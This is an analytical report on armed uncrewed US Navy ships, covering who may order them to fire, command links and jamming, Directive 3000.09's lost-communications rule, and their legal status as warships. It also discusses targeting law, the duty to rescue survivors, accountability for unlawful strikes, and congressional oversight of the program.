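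Congress must pass a law to create a new unified combatant command, and it could attach conditions such as reports on waivers and accidents. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft already included permission for a similar command. But the November memo says that if Congress does not pass the legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could then give the organization part of its intended role before Congress agrees on how to oversee it.

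## Who may order a shot and how the order reaches the ship

Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment over the use of force, but it does not specify which officer would order an uncrewed ship to fire. The military calls the power to give that order *weapons release authority*. On a crewed destroyer, the captain normally holds it, within limits set by more senior commanders, and can delegate it to the officer in charge of the combat center during a watch. An uncrewed ship has no captain aboard, so the Navy has to give the authority to somebody else, who needs a reliable way to send the order to the launcher.

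### Who would hold release authority

The Navy does not seem to have announced who could order an uncrewed ship to fire. The closest public statement came in April 2026 from Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, director of the Navy's surface warfare division. In Defense One's *Why the US can’t copy Ukraine’s robot navy*, he said that even with thousands of robot ships, "command and control will remain as it is", and that commanders and commanding officers would still be accountable for the proper use of every system.

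Accountability is broader than release authority, because a captain answers for everything a ship does, including shots that a subordinate ordered. Trinque's statement is therefore consistent both with a destroyer captain approving each missile and with an admiral's staff approving a list of targets the day before. The statement described current practice, which can change quickly. Trinque also said that the sea drones the United States had sent to the Middle East were there to improve awareness and not to attack, but about three months later American explosive boats hit Bandar Abbas.

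An officer on a nearby destroyer is the most obvious candidate. The destroyer's crew may already be tracking the target, and it can talk to the uncrewed ship by direct radio, without a satellite. The main limit is the curve of the earth. A standard estimate of radio range over the sea, in kilometers, is:

range = 4.12 × (√height of one antenna + √height of the other)

If the destroyer's antenna is 19 meters above the water and the uncrewed ship's is 8 meters, the radio range between them is about 30 kilometers. An aircraft at 3,000 meters could relay messages to the uncrewed ship from about 237 kilometers away, but somebody has to keep the aircraft there.

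An uncrewed vessel could have difficulty staying within 30 kilometers of a destroyer. Defense One gives a carrier strike group's speed as more than 35 miles per hour, or about 30 knots, while the Navy requires only 25 knots of its new medium vessels. If the two ships started side by side at those speeds, the uncrewed vessel would be out of direct radio range in a little over three hours. Rear Admiral Doug Sasse, the Navy's assessment chief, told the same conference as Trinque that a vessel with the speed, range and endurance to travel with a strike group "starts to look like a frigate" or a destroyer. Building such vessels would lose the Navy much of the saving that made uncrewed ships attractive.

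A commander ashore would be safer and could have a larger staff, including lawyers. The arrangement would be familiar for cruise missile strikes on land, because headquarters ashore already assign many of the targets. But the commander would depend entirely on long-distance communications and might know less about what was happening around the target.

The Navy could also put a few people on the ship. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the planned large vessels might more accurately be called "optionally or lightly manned", because they might sometimes carry a small crew, especially in the early years. An officer aboard could order or stop a launch even if communications failed completely. The Navy would then have to risk that officer's life and provide somewhere to sleep, and Defiant has no space for people.

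Who may order a shot may depend on the weapon. A headquarters might approve missiles against land targets, a destroyer captain might approve those against ships, and a defensive gun might operate under permission given before the voyage. The Department of the Navy's *Unmanned Campaign Framework* (2021) allows for such differences because it treats autonomy as something that can vary between a vessel and its individual systems. The framework also promises decision-making that puts "humans at the apex of command", a phrase that describes a commander who sets broad objectives at least as well as one who approves each launch.

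### One shot, step by step

The Navy has not published a firing procedure for these ships. This simplified example shows what a remote launch would require. An uncrewed ship carries four anti-ship missiles. A destroyer 60 kilometers away controls it by satellite, and the destroyer's captain has the authority to order a launch. At 10:00 the destroyer's helicopter detects an unknown vessel 150 kilometers from the uncrewed ship, moving at 30 knots.

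| Step | Who acts, and where | What crosses the link with the uncrewed ship | Finished at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Helicopter crew | Nothing, unless the ship's own sensors made the detection | 10:00 |
| Identification | Watch team on the destroyer | Any pictures or signals the ship has collected | 10:05 |
| Decision | Captain on the destroyer | The ship's position, condition and available missiles | 10:09 |
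| Order | Captain, through a weapons operator on the destroyer | An authenticated order with the target's position | 10:09:30 |
| Checks | Software on the uncrewed ship | Acceptance or rejection of the order | Just before 10:10 |
| Launch | Launcher on the uncrewed ship | A report that the missile has left, or a fault | 10:10 |
| Assessment | Helicopter crew and watch team | The number of missiles left and the state of the launcher | After 10:18 |

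The watch team must identify the vessel the helicopter has found. The team can compare the vessel's radar and radio signals with known ones, check whether the vessel is broadcasting a civilian identity, and call it by radio. The helicopter might get close enough for a photograph. In some operations these checks are not enough, and an uncrewed ship cannot send sailors across to inspect a cargo. Trinque cited the destroyer Spruance, which had just stopped a ship running the American blockade of Iran, and said, "You need manned platforms for that."

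If the best picture comes from the uncrewed ship's own camera, a damaged link can still carry an order to fire when it is too slow to send the picture a person would need to make that decision. Suppose the link normally carries 64,000 bits per second. A two-megabyte photograph takes just over four minutes to send, while a 2,000-bit firing order takes a few hundredths of a second. If jamming reduces the link to 2,400 bits per second, the order still gets through in less than a second, but the photograph takes an hour and 51 minutes.

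The captain then decides under the *rules of engagement*, which are senior commanders' orders on when their forces may use weapons and who must give permission. The rules might allow the captain to attack any warship of a declared enemy, or only a vessel that has attacked or is clearly about to. The captain must also consider who else is near the target and whether another weapon would be better. To judge this, the captain needs to know what the uncrewed ship can do, because ordering a shot from a ship with an empty launcher wastes time the captain may not have.

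The order should identify the ship, the missile and the target, give the target's position, course and speed, and state when somebody last observed them. It should also have an expiry time, so that an order delayed by an hour of jamming does not cause a launch when it arrives.

The ship has to *authenticate* the order, which means confirming that it came from someone entitled to give it and that nobody has changed it. One common method uses a secret key stored at both ends. The destroyer's computer combines the key with the text of the order to calculate a short code, and sends the code with the order. The ship's computer repeats the calculation and rejects the order if the codes differ, as they would if even one digit of the target's position had been changed. Each order also needs its own number, because an enemy could otherwise record a genuine order and transmit it again later.

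Authentication proves where an order came from, but not that it is sensible or lawful. For example, a captain who has mistaken a tanker for a warship can send an authentic order to sink it.

Other checks cover what sailors aboard would notice. The software has to confirm that the missile is working, that the ship is in an area where it may fire, that it is not rolling too much, and that no aircraft or boat is in the way. It must also check that nobody is on deck, since maintenance crews sometimes board these ships. No crew is there to fight the fire if a missile ignites but fails to leave its cell.

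The captain can cancel the launch until the missile leaves. After that, the uncrewed ship may have no further part in the attack, since an aircraft or satellite can send any course corrections straight to the missile.

At 300 meters per second, the missile takes eight minutes and 20 seconds to cover 150 kilometers, so it arrives at about 10:18. The uncrewed ship is too far away to see whether it hit, so the helicopter crew or another sensor has to check. If nobody can, the captain must guess whether to assume success or fire again, which would use one of the ship's three remaining missiles.

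### A quarter of a second, ten minutes

A *geostationary satellite* stays above one point on the equator at a height of about 36,000 kilometers. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel from the destroyer up to the satellite and down to the uncrewed ship, and the reply takes just as long. In the illustration, 1,100 seconds pass between the first detection and the missile's arrival, so one exchange by satellite takes less than a two-thousandth of that time.

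Delay matters even less to the target's position, because a ship at 30 knots moves only about 4 meters in a quarter of a second. In the ten minutes between detection and launch, it moves about 9 kilometers, so if nobody kept watching it, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 270 square kilometers. After 20 minutes, the area would be four times as large. Keeping the ship in view from a helicopter would reduce that area, but a faster radio would not.

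Defense against a missile leaves much less time. A *sea-skimming* missile flies just above the waves to stay below the horizon for as long as possible. The same range formula gives the distance at which a radar can first detect it, with the missile's height in place of the second antenna's. A radar at 19 meters can first detect a missile flying at 3 meters from about 25 kilometers away. For a radar at 8 meters, which might be more typical of a small uncrewed ship, the distance is about 19 kilometers.

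| Missile speed | Time to impact if first seen at 25 km | Time to impact if first seen at 19 km |
|---|---|---|
| 300 meters per second | 83 seconds | 63 seconds |
| 850 meters per second | 29 seconds | 22 seconds |

Suppose a distant supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice an alert and open the right display, and 40 seconds to decide that the object is a missile and approve a shot. Against the slower missile, the destroyer's higher radar would leave 23 seconds for the defensive weapon to work, while the uncrewed ship's lower radar would leave 3. The faster missile would hit before the supervisor had finished with either radar. Removing the satellite delay would add only half a second. The Navy could save far more time by giving permission in advance, which is why it uses automatic modes for this kind of defense.

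Delay matters when a person aims by hand. A gunner using a satellite link sees a boat where it was a quarter of a second earlier, and each correction takes another quarter of a second to reach the ship. A boat crossing at 35 knots moves 9 meters in that half second, more than the length of a Corsair. The usual solution is for the person to choose the boat and for software on the ship to aim. Under the Department of Defense's definitions, a weapon that works this way can still be semi-autonomous.

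A missing link causes much longer delays than a slow one. If a link works for only five minutes in every 30, an order sent at a random moment waits about ten minutes on average and up to 25 at worst. A warship can travel more than 9 kilometers during the average wait. For an attack on a ship, signal delay therefore matters much less than the captain's decision, the age of the target data and, above all, whether a link is working.

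### The lost-communications rule

The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required developers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapons would not select and engage any target that an authorized operator had not already selected (paragraph 4.c.(1)).

Under the rule, a ship that lost its link could still attack a frigate the captain had already chosen, but it could not look for a second one. The word "degraded" extended the rule to slow links that carry text but no pictures.

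The 2023 version omits this sentence, and its paragraph on semi-autonomous weapons, now 1.2.d.(1), does not mention communications. Other parts of the text still imply much of the old rule. A weapon meant to choose its own targets after losing contact would not qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption, so the Navy would usually need senior approval for it. Under paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b), a weapon that reaches its intended limits of time or area must stop or get operator input, and a ship that has lost contact with its operator could only stop.

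The practical change may be small. Senior officials could also approve exceptions under the 2012 version, and Scharre did not include this change when he annotated the most significant ones in 2023.

But the 2012 sentence was easier to test. An engineer could cut the link, show the weapon a new target and see what it did. The newer text depends on how designers *intended* the weapon to work. If a software fault made a weapon choose a new target after losing its link, this would count as a failure under the 2023 glossary, which lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the possible causes. The Pentagon has to reduce the risk of such failures to "acceptable levels" but, as Scharre points out, does not expect zero failures. Restoring the 2012 sentence in the rewrite ordered this year would take little work and would give designers of uncrewed ships one plain requirement instead of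 several that they have to combine.

### What a cut-off ship could do

A ship's software must first distinguish a lost link from deliberate silence, because a strike group may stop transmitting to hide from an enemy. Sasse noted that a ship crossing the Pacific has nothing to hide behind and may be "under observation" the whole way. One solution is to schedule short signals to the ship and have its software declare the link lost after it misses several. The ship can also receive orders without transmitting, which avoids revealing its position, but the captain would not know whether an order had arrived.

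The Navy has not published what an armed ship would do next. Its 2021 framework calls autonomy "critical" when communications are "limited or unreliable", but does not distinguish between sailing and firing in those conditions.

Under a **hold-fire** rule, the ship keeps sailing but locks its launcher until the link returns. This gives the best protection against an unwanted attack, but it also lets an enemy disarm the ship by jamming the link, without hitting the ship. Jamming eight ships with four missiles each would take 32 missiles out of the battle, at least for a while. The jammer would be at risk, however, because it is a powerful transmitter that American forces can locate and attack.

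A ship that has lost contact could sail to a port or an agreed meeting place. This makes sense if its radio has broken, but if the cause is jamming, an enemy could clear an area of American ships by switching on a transmitter. The enemy might also follow the ship to the meeting place and find a crewed warship there. A shorter retreat would often be better. If the jamming reaches 50 nautical miles from its source, a ship at 25 knots can leave it within two hours, provided the jammer does not follow.

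An uncrewed ship could be allowed to finish an authorized attack after losing its radio link, which would stop an enemy from saving a target by jamming at the last moment. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could then adjust their flight and complete the attack after losing the radio signal, according to Just Security.

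The drawback is that nobody can call off the attack if circumstances change before the launch, for example if the two governments agree to a ceasefire. An expiry time on the order limits this risk. Fifteen minutes would let the ship in the illustration launch despite a brief interruption, but stop it from acting on the order an hour later. An order to attack a fixed target, such as a pier, might reasonably last longer, although people could still move into the area around it.

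It can be hard to prove after an attack that a person selected the target. In 2021 a United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The drones were used against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that they had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's strikes. An American ship that had lost contact with its operators could lead to the same dispute unless it kept a record of the order it was following.

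The ship could defend itself by continuing to shoot down missiles automatically. Otherwise, an enemy could jam the ship and then attack it while it couldn't fire back. But jamming also cuts off the supervisor who could stop a mistake. Scharre notes that under the 2012 directive, the exempt defensive weapons were in the same place as the people they protected, who could shut one down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped that condition. If an uncrewed ship loses its link, nobody can stop its weapons remotely or by hand.

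The Navy could reduce the danger by restricting the gun on a cut-off ship to objects flying toward it faster than 200 meters per second and less than 50 meters above the water. An airliner may be fast enough but flies much higher, and a fishing boat or a helicopter is too slow. These limits would leave the ship vulnerable to slow drones and explosive boats, though it could use decoys against some of them, or turn away, without risking anyone's life. The ship is supposed to be expendable, so the Navy can accept some of that risk.

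The best choice is probably a combination that commanders set before each voyage. A cut-off ship might finish an attack ordered within the last fifteen minutes, defend itself only against fast, low missiles, and sail out of the jamming. If it had still heard nothing after two days, it could head for port. These settings should be kept secret, because an enemy who knew any of them could influence the ship by choosing when to jam it.

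### If the controlling ship sinks

The link can also fail because the people at the other end are dead. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised this problem in November 2026, a month after the Navy announced that an uncrewed ship had deployed with the Theodore Roosevelt. It cited Admiral Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, who had said in Venice in October that uncrewed systems had proved themselves in Ukraine, but challenged listeners to "go try pulling that off" across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. A replacement destroyer would take about a week to cover that distance at 30 knots.

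When a captain dies on a crewed warship, the next officer takes over with the same crew, sensors and weapons. Replacing the controller of an uncrewed ship is harder. The successor needs the authority to give orders, the keys to authenticate them, a working link and trained operators. If the controller was aboard a destroyer that sank, the successor also needs the information its crew had, such as which contact was a fishing boat and which was an enemy frigate, and any of it stored only on the destroyer is lost.

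Another destroyer could keep a copy of the information and take over at once if it was close enough or had a satellite link. But if it already had eight uncrewed ships of its own and took on eight more, its supervisor would have sixteen, above the limit of twelve that the simple formula gave for the open ocean. This would happen in the middle of a battle, when each ship needs more attention than usual.

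A headquarters ashore is less likely to be lost than a destroyer, but jamming may cut it off from the ships. Alternatively, the ships could hold fire until a new commander contacted them. This is the safest rule, but it would make the destroyer an even more valuable target.

A handover can also leave a ship with two commanders. Suppose an explosion wrecks a destroyer's antennas without sinking the ship. A second destroyer takes over the uncrewed ships, but an hour later the first repairs its radio and starts sending orders again. The uncrewed ships would then receive authentic orders from both destroyers. Computer networks face a similar problem when a server that seemed to have failed comes back. A common solution is to number each period of control. When the second destroyer takes over, it starts period two, and the uncrewed ships reject any order marked period one.

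Nobody seems to have settled publicly what should happen to the last orders of a captain who has been killed. If the captain authorized a missile launch two minutes before the destroyer sank, the old lost-communications rule would still let the uncrewed ship fire, because an authorized person had selected the target. But the captain, who understood the reasons for the attack, could no longer call it off, and the successor might not know about the order. A cautious rule would suspend all orders the ship had not yet carried out when control passed to the successor, until the successor confirmed them. The Navy could more easily keep Trinque's assurance that a commander will always be accountable if it named each successor before the ships sailed.

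### Forged orders

An enemy who cannot block an uncrewed ship's communications might try to send it false orders. Good authentication makes an order very hard to forge without a key. A stolen key is more dangerous because orders sent with it look genuine. The enemy might get one from a captured ship, a spy or a hacked computer on the destroyer. Giving each uncrewed ship its own key would limit the damage from a capture, and the Navy could cancel any key it knew was lost.

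An enemy could also exploit an emergency handover by jamming the real controller and then pretending to be its replacement. A ship with loose rules for accepting a new controller might obey the impostor. If the rules are strict, the ship might reject the real replacement and remain useless for the rest of the battle.

The enemy may not need to forge an order. False satellite navigation signals could make the ship miscalculate its position, and a false radar contact could lead the captain to order an attack on an empty patch of sea or a neutral ship. Cryptographic keys would not help, because the order would be authentic. The best protection is to compare readings from independent sensors.

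The 2012 directive required weapons to be robust enough to minimize failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". Human Rights Watch objected when the 2023 version deleted those words. A Pentagon official said the change was for "technical accuracy" and that people had asked what "control" meant. Human Rights Watch replied that "control" was the right word because it covers both a person's judgment and the physical ability to act on it.

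Despite the deletion, the 2023 text still requires weapons to be protected from hijacking. Paragraph 1.2.a.(2) calls for suitable cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion to what could happen if unauthorized people interfered with the weapon. "Interfering" is arguably broader than taking control, since it also covers jamming and false signals. But Human Rights Watch's criticism has some merit for uncrewed ships in particular. The official said that the directive should focus on human judgment, but a captain's judgment, however good, cannot stop a missile ship that someone else controls.

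The Navy could require two officers in separate places to send matching orders before a ship would fire, so that one stolen key would not be enough to order a shot. But both orders would have to reach the ship. If each has a 70 percent chance of arriving in time despite jamming, and the chances are independent, both will arrive only 49 percent of the time. The Navy would lose three in ten of the shots it could have taken on one officer's order.

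## Whether a ship without a crew may lawfully fight

Even if the Navy settles who may order an uncrewed ship to fire, international law might not allow that ship to attack. Under the traditional law of naval warfare, only a warship may exercise *belligerent rights*, which include attacking the enemy, searching and capturing merchant ships, and enforcing a blockade.

The rule goes back to privateers, private ships that governments licensed to plunder enemy trade. After governments abolished privateering in 1856, they needed a way to tell a naval ship from a private one. In 1907 they agreed on the conditions for turning a merchant ship into a warship, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) still uses much the same test. The United States never joined UNCLOS but has treated most of it as customary law since 1983, as Parmley and Pedrozo of the US Naval War College explain in the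 Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022).

### The four parts of the definition

Article 29 of UNCLOS defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears external marks of its military status and nationality, is commanded by a commissioned officer named in the service list, and has a crew under military discipline. If the Navy armed Seahawk and a team on a destroyer supervised it, would Seahawk meet this definition?

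Seahawk must first count as a "ship", a word UNCLOS does not define. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, note that the convention seems to assume a master and crew. But *From technology to law*, a legal paper on sea drones, points out that none of the treaty definitions it examined requires people on board. Seahawk is a 145-ton vessel that crosses oceans, so it would be strange to say it is not a ship.

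Seahawk belongs to the armed forces because the Navy owns it. A contractor-owned vessel, an option the Navy has left open for its new medium class, would be a harder case because it is unclear whether "belonging" means ownership, control or responsibility. The requirement for external marks is easy to meet, because a ship can fly a naval flag with nobody aboard.

The commissioned officer could be the destroyer's captain. Schmitt and Goddard thought that treating remote control as command would stretch the concept. But CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* cites a view, based on American, French, Dutch and NATO doctrine, that a commander need not make every decision and can be some distance from the action. *From technology to law* also accepts a remote commander, but not a computer program, because only a person can hold a commission. One officer could presumably command several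 ships, since Article 29 does not require a different officer for each.

The main dispute is over the crew.

### Does the crew have to be on board?

The current *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, which the Navy shares with the Marine Corps and Coast Guard, says there is "no requirement the commanding officer or crew be physically on board" (U.S. Marine Corps, 2022). The Navy may designate an uncrewed vessel a United States Ship (USS), and therefore a warship, if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew mans it "by remote or other means". Parmley and Pedrozo say the Chief of Naval Operations makes the designation. The Navy does not seem to have announced one for Seahawk or any other uncrewed vessel.

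The history of the rule supports this reading. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, find no evidence that the rule's drafters in 1907 meant to exclude uncrewed ships, which they had no reason to consider. The drafters wanted the people who used violence at sea to answer to a government, and sailors who control an uncrewed ship from a console on a destroyer answer to one.

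Schmitt and Goddard, however, think that a vessel with nobody aboard fails the crew requirement on a plain reading. *From technology to law* agrees and calls the physical presence of a crew decisive. By that test, Seahawk would qualify if a few sailors were aboard just to operate the weapons, but not if the same sailors operated them from the destroyer.

A vessel that fails the test may still be able to fight lawfully. Schmitt and Goddard argue that a navy can use it as a *means of warfare*, like a torpedo or missile. The warship that uses the vessel is then exercising its own right to attack, and must actually control it. In *From technology to law*, the right belongs to the state, which may use a sea drone as it would any other weapon.

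This reading suits explosive boats. In 2024 Ukrainian sea drones reportedly sank several Russian naval vessels, and Ukraine does not seem to have classified the drones as warships. The *Newport Manual*, a guide to the law of naval warfare from the US Naval War College, treats such expendable boats as weapons, as Kraska explained in *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (Lieber Institute, 2025). The Corsairs that hit Bandar Abbas would presumably count as weapons too.

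Parmley and Pedrozo write that an uncrewed vessel that will take part in hostilities must either be designated a warship or be launched from one, so that it acts as the warship's extension. The second option suits Seahawk less well, because it sails from its own pier rather than from a warship.

Seahawk would be most restricted if other countries accepted it as a ship but not as a warship. Nasu and Letts explain that such a vessel could attack only if a warship had launched it and kept enough control over it. Otherwise, it could use force only in self-defense. The table applies each reading to an armed ship that left port by itself.

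| How the law classifies the ship | Officers on a destroyer direct its attack | Officers ashore direct its attack |
|---|---|---|
| Warship with a remote crew | Lawful | Lawful |
| Weapon | Lawful if the destroyer really controls it | Probably lawful, as a weapon of the state |
| Ship, but not a warship | Doubtful, because the destroyer did not launch it | Lawful only in self-defense |

### How strong is the American position?

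The American reading fits the purpose of Article 29 better than its wording. Kraska, writing for the South Korean maritime institute KIMS, said the Handbook reflected existing law. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, an article on the website of the Chinese think tank SCSPI, called the Handbook's treatment of maritime drones the "most egregious example" of an attempt to make international law unilaterally.

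The *Newport Manual* supports the Handbook and goes further. According to Kraska, it says that even a vessel operating independently of human decisions may have a commander and crew on another ship or ashore. But this is weak independent support, because the same center at the Naval War College produced both books and Pedrozo worked on both. Just Security says the manual is written from the perspective of the major maritime powers' practice. There is little practice elsewhere. Australia classifies such craft as "naval vessels", a broader category than warships.

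The Navy's case is strongest if a named officer and a military team control each attack. It would be much weaker if contractors controlled the attacks, because they are not under military discipline. The Handbook requires military personnel to direct and carry out belligerent acts from any vessel, "however classified". A company could therefore own and maintain an armed ship, but its employees should not fire the missiles.

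The Handbook does not address whether an uncrewed ship remains a warship while its remote crew cannot control it, as would happen if jamming cut Seahawk off for two days. The sensible view is that it does, because its status depends on who is in charge of it, not on whether the radio works. Otherwise an enemy could change a ship's legal status by jamming it.

Warship status would also let Seahawk order a merchant ship to stop, and the law might permit an attack if the ship refused. But without sailors to send aboard, Seahawk could not search or capture a ship that obeyed.

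### Seizure in peace and war

In peacetime, a Navy vessel is protected from seizure whether or not it is a warship. The Handbook says that all the Navy's uncrewed systems are American sovereign property and immune from foreign jurisdiction. Other countries may not arrest, search or inspect them.

In December 2016, China seized an ocean drone that the survey ship USNS Bowditch was recovering about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines. The Pentagon called the drone a "sovereign immune vessel", and China returned it five days later. Nasu and Letts conclude that China had no right to take the drone, however it was classified, because it was government property. The incident also showed that legal immunity does not physically protect an unattended vessel.

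Classification matters more near a foreign coast. Ships have a right of *innocent passage*, which lets them cross another country's territorial sea if they keep moving and do not threaten that country's security. If a warship breaks the coastal country's rules, that country may complain or order it to leave, but may not seize it. A weapon has no right of passage. Nasu and Letts warn that a country that did not accept an armed uncrewed vessel as a ship might seize it, or even destroy it and claim self-defense.

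Warship status could also affect how the United States may respond to an attack on an uncrewed vessel. *From technology to law* argues that violence against a warship can amount to an armed attack, which permits force in self-defense, but that violence against a weapon would not in itself amount to one.

Schmitt and Goddard explain that in wartime an enemy may attack an uncrewed military vessel or keep it as booty, even if the vessel would have been immune in peacetime.

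### Choosing a target from a distance

An attack from an uncrewed ship must follow the same rules as any other. *Distinction* means attacking only lawful military targets. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precautions* include checking the target, choosing the least harmful weapon that will work, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

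A destroyer captain who orders an uncrewed ship to fire at an enemy frigate 150 kilometers away can apply the first two rules about as well as if the missile came from the destroyer. The frigate would be too far away to see from either ship, so the captain would have to rely on a helicopter or other sensors in both cases. The task is also simpler than on land, because under the law of naval warfare the captain mainly has to determine whether a vessel is a lawful target, not who each person aboard is.

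Recognizing a ship is still not enough to decide whether it may be attacked, because the answer also depends on what the ship is doing. Hospital ships, lifeboats, small coastal fishing boats and vessels that have surrendered are protected. An enemy merchant ship is normally protected too, but it can become a target by carrying troops, sailing in a convoy escorted by enemy warships or resisting a search. A distant officer with an old photograph could easily get these judgments wrong.

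Schmitt and Goddard give the example of a commander who sends a vessel that cannot tell warships from civilian ships into a port that both use, to attack whatever it finds. That order would be clearly unlawful. Using the same vessel might be lawful far out at sea against a convoy in which every ship is a legitimate target.

Software cannot weigh civilian deaths against military advantage as the proportionality rule requires, but people can limit what it does. Schmitt and Goddard suggest programming a vessel not to fire if any ship other than the target is within the weapon's destructive radius. They expect proportionality to cause fewer problems at sea than elsewhere because the sea is large and often empty.

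Having nobody aboard may make the duty to take precautions more demanding. A captain might reasonably refuse to send sailors close to a suspicious vessel to identify it. An uncrewed ship would put no sailors at risk, so Schmitt and Goddard argue that a commander who has one available must use it when doing so is feasible and would really help verify the target.

Without the link, the captain also cannot call off the attack if the frigate surrenders before the launch. A crew aboard the firing ship could still hold fire if they heard the helicopter's report, but an uncrewed ship set to finish authorized attacks would launch the missile. The United States holds that forces are required to accept a surrender only when doing so is feasible, so the attack might be lawful even though it would kill sailors who had surrendered.

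### Survivors in the water

If a missile sinks a frigate, a hundred sailors may be left in the sea. Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the warring parties, after each engagement, to take "all possible measures" without delay to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. Commanders do not have to attempt this while nearby enemy forces are still fighting, or if it would put their own crews at unacceptable risk.

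The uncrewed ship is 150 kilometers away and would take about three and a quarter hours to get there at 25 knots. If the destroyer is 60 kilometers farther off, it would take about three hours and 47 minutes at 30 knots. Survivors in cold water might not live that long. The helicopter could report their position at once and perhaps lift a few of them.

An uncrewed ship like Defiant would arrive with no cabins, medical supplies or crew to pull anyone out. *Naval robots and rescue* (Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard, 2017) warns that when only uncrewed vessels are close enough to help, "all possible measures" may amount to none. The Navy could comply with the convention while the survivors drowned, because the ships it had bought could not help them.

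They argue that designers of larger uncrewed vessels therefore have at least a moral duty to provide some means of rescue. The simplest is to detect survivors and report their position to anyone who can reach them, including the enemy. A more useful ship could also drop life rafts. They doubted that the most ambitious option, taking survivors aboard, was technically feasible yet. Survivors might also need medical care that nobody aboard could give, or try to sabotage the ship or take it over.

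One objection is that nobody expects a torpedo or a mine to rescue its victims. The duty to rescue falls on people, and a navy can meet it with other ships. This argument is convincing for an explosive boat, which destroys itself, but less so for a missile ship, which survives its attack and may be the only vessel for many miles.

Another objection is that rescue equipment takes up space and that stopping to help may reveal the ship's position. Germany made similar arguments for its submarines after the Second World War. In 1942, Allied forces attacked a U-boat while it was rescuing survivors of the liner Laconia, and Admiral Karl Dönitz then ordered U-boat commanders to stop such rescues. The Nuremberg tribunal did not base Dönitz's sentence on breaches of the law of submarine warfare.

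A U-boat captain who stopped to help survivors risked the lives of his crew, whereas an uncrewed ship risks only equipment, and the Navy describes its new vessels as suited to greater risks. Rafts would be a small addition to a ship that can carry 25 metric tons. Accommodation for survivors would be much harder to add, especially since Congress wanted the Navy's MASC vessels built without systems to support people.

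### Who answers for an unlawful strike?

Suppose the missile instead sinks a neutral ferry that the supervisor had identified as the frigate. The United States would be responsible as a state because its armed forces carried out the attack, but it would be harder to decide whether any individual was to blame.

The supervisor is the obvious person to examine first. A supervisor who approved the target despite seeing a ferry's identification signal could be guilty of a war crime. But war crimes generally require intent or recklessness, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not one. The same is true on crewed ships. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and nobody aboard the cruiser was prosecuted.

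The commander who ordered the mission may be more to blame than the supervisor. If the commander knowingly sent a ship with poor sensors into a busy strait with orders to attack anything large, the order itself was unlawful. The case against the commander is weaker if the order was reasonable and the software failed unexpectedly. Commanders can be liable for failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but this rule does not cover software, which is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

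The officials and lawyers who approved the weapon also have duties. Schmitt and Goddard say that a legal review should test the sensors, weapons and remote control together, because parts that are lawful separately may not work properly as a system. Approving a weapon despite tests showing that it could not recognize a ferry would be a serious failure. But the reviewers are far removed from any particular attack, and prosecutors would struggle to prove them criminally responsible for it.

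The accountability gap that worries Human Rights Watch could therefore remain when several people each make a small, understandable mistake. Punishing the ship would do nothing for the ferry's passengers or their families, although Sparrow and colleagues note that some philosophers would hold the machine responsible. The state can pay compensation, but paying it does not establish who should have acted differently.

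A weapon can pass legal review because its designers intend it for waters with few civilians, but a commander may later use it elsewhere. The reviewers can then blame the commander for using it there, while the commander blames them for approving it. The Navy could most easily close this gap in responsibility by writing the review's conditions into every mission order and requiring a named officer to sign any exception.

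## Objections from Congress and naval analysts

In 2019, the Navy asked Congress for its first two large uncrewed missile ships, and Congress restricted them that year. Lawmakers doubted that the ships would work and that the Navy knew how it would use them. A year later, they also wanted proof that an armed ship would comply with the law of war.

### What Congress required

Two laws a year control what the Navy buys. The authorization act sets policy and approves programs, and the appropriations act provides the money.

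Some of the early resistance to the Navy's Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (LUSVs) was about saving an aircraft carrier. The Navy planned to buy ten LUSVs over five years for about $3 billion. The Pentagon also wanted to retire the carrier Harry S. Truman halfway through its 50-year life, and justified this partly by its investment in uncrewed technology. That "shined a spotlight" on the new ships, a person familiar with the lawmakers' thinking said in Defense News' *The US Navy gets its large unmanned surface vessels in 2020* (2019).

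The authorization act for fiscal year 2020 allowed only one LUSV, but the appropriations act funded both that the Navy wanted. It provided $209.2 million for the two ships and $50 million to design the LUSV without a vertical launching system. House and Senate appropriators wrote in an agreement that adding a launching system "may be addressed in future fiscal years". They also withheld money for designing later LUSVs until the Navy briefed Congress on how it planned to buy them.

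Section 1034 of the 2020 authorization act has lasted longer. It requires the Navy to name a senior civilian expert, the Senior Technical Authority, for each class of ship. Before the Navy first spends procurement money on a new class, this official must certify that every critical system "has been demonstrated through testing of a prototype or identical component" in a realistic environment. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Senior Technical Authority for each naval vessel class*, covers "manned, unmanned, and optionally-manned craft".

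The restrictions for fiscal year 2021 were tougher than the previous year's. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 6395* (2020) would have banned buying any LUSVs that year until Congress received a certification that the technology was mature. The final act, which became law on 1 January 2021, replaced the ban with a reporting requirement before any purchase. Congress also provided only $238.9 million of the $579.9 million the Navy requested for large uncrewed vehicles, including undersea ones, according to the Congressional Research Service.

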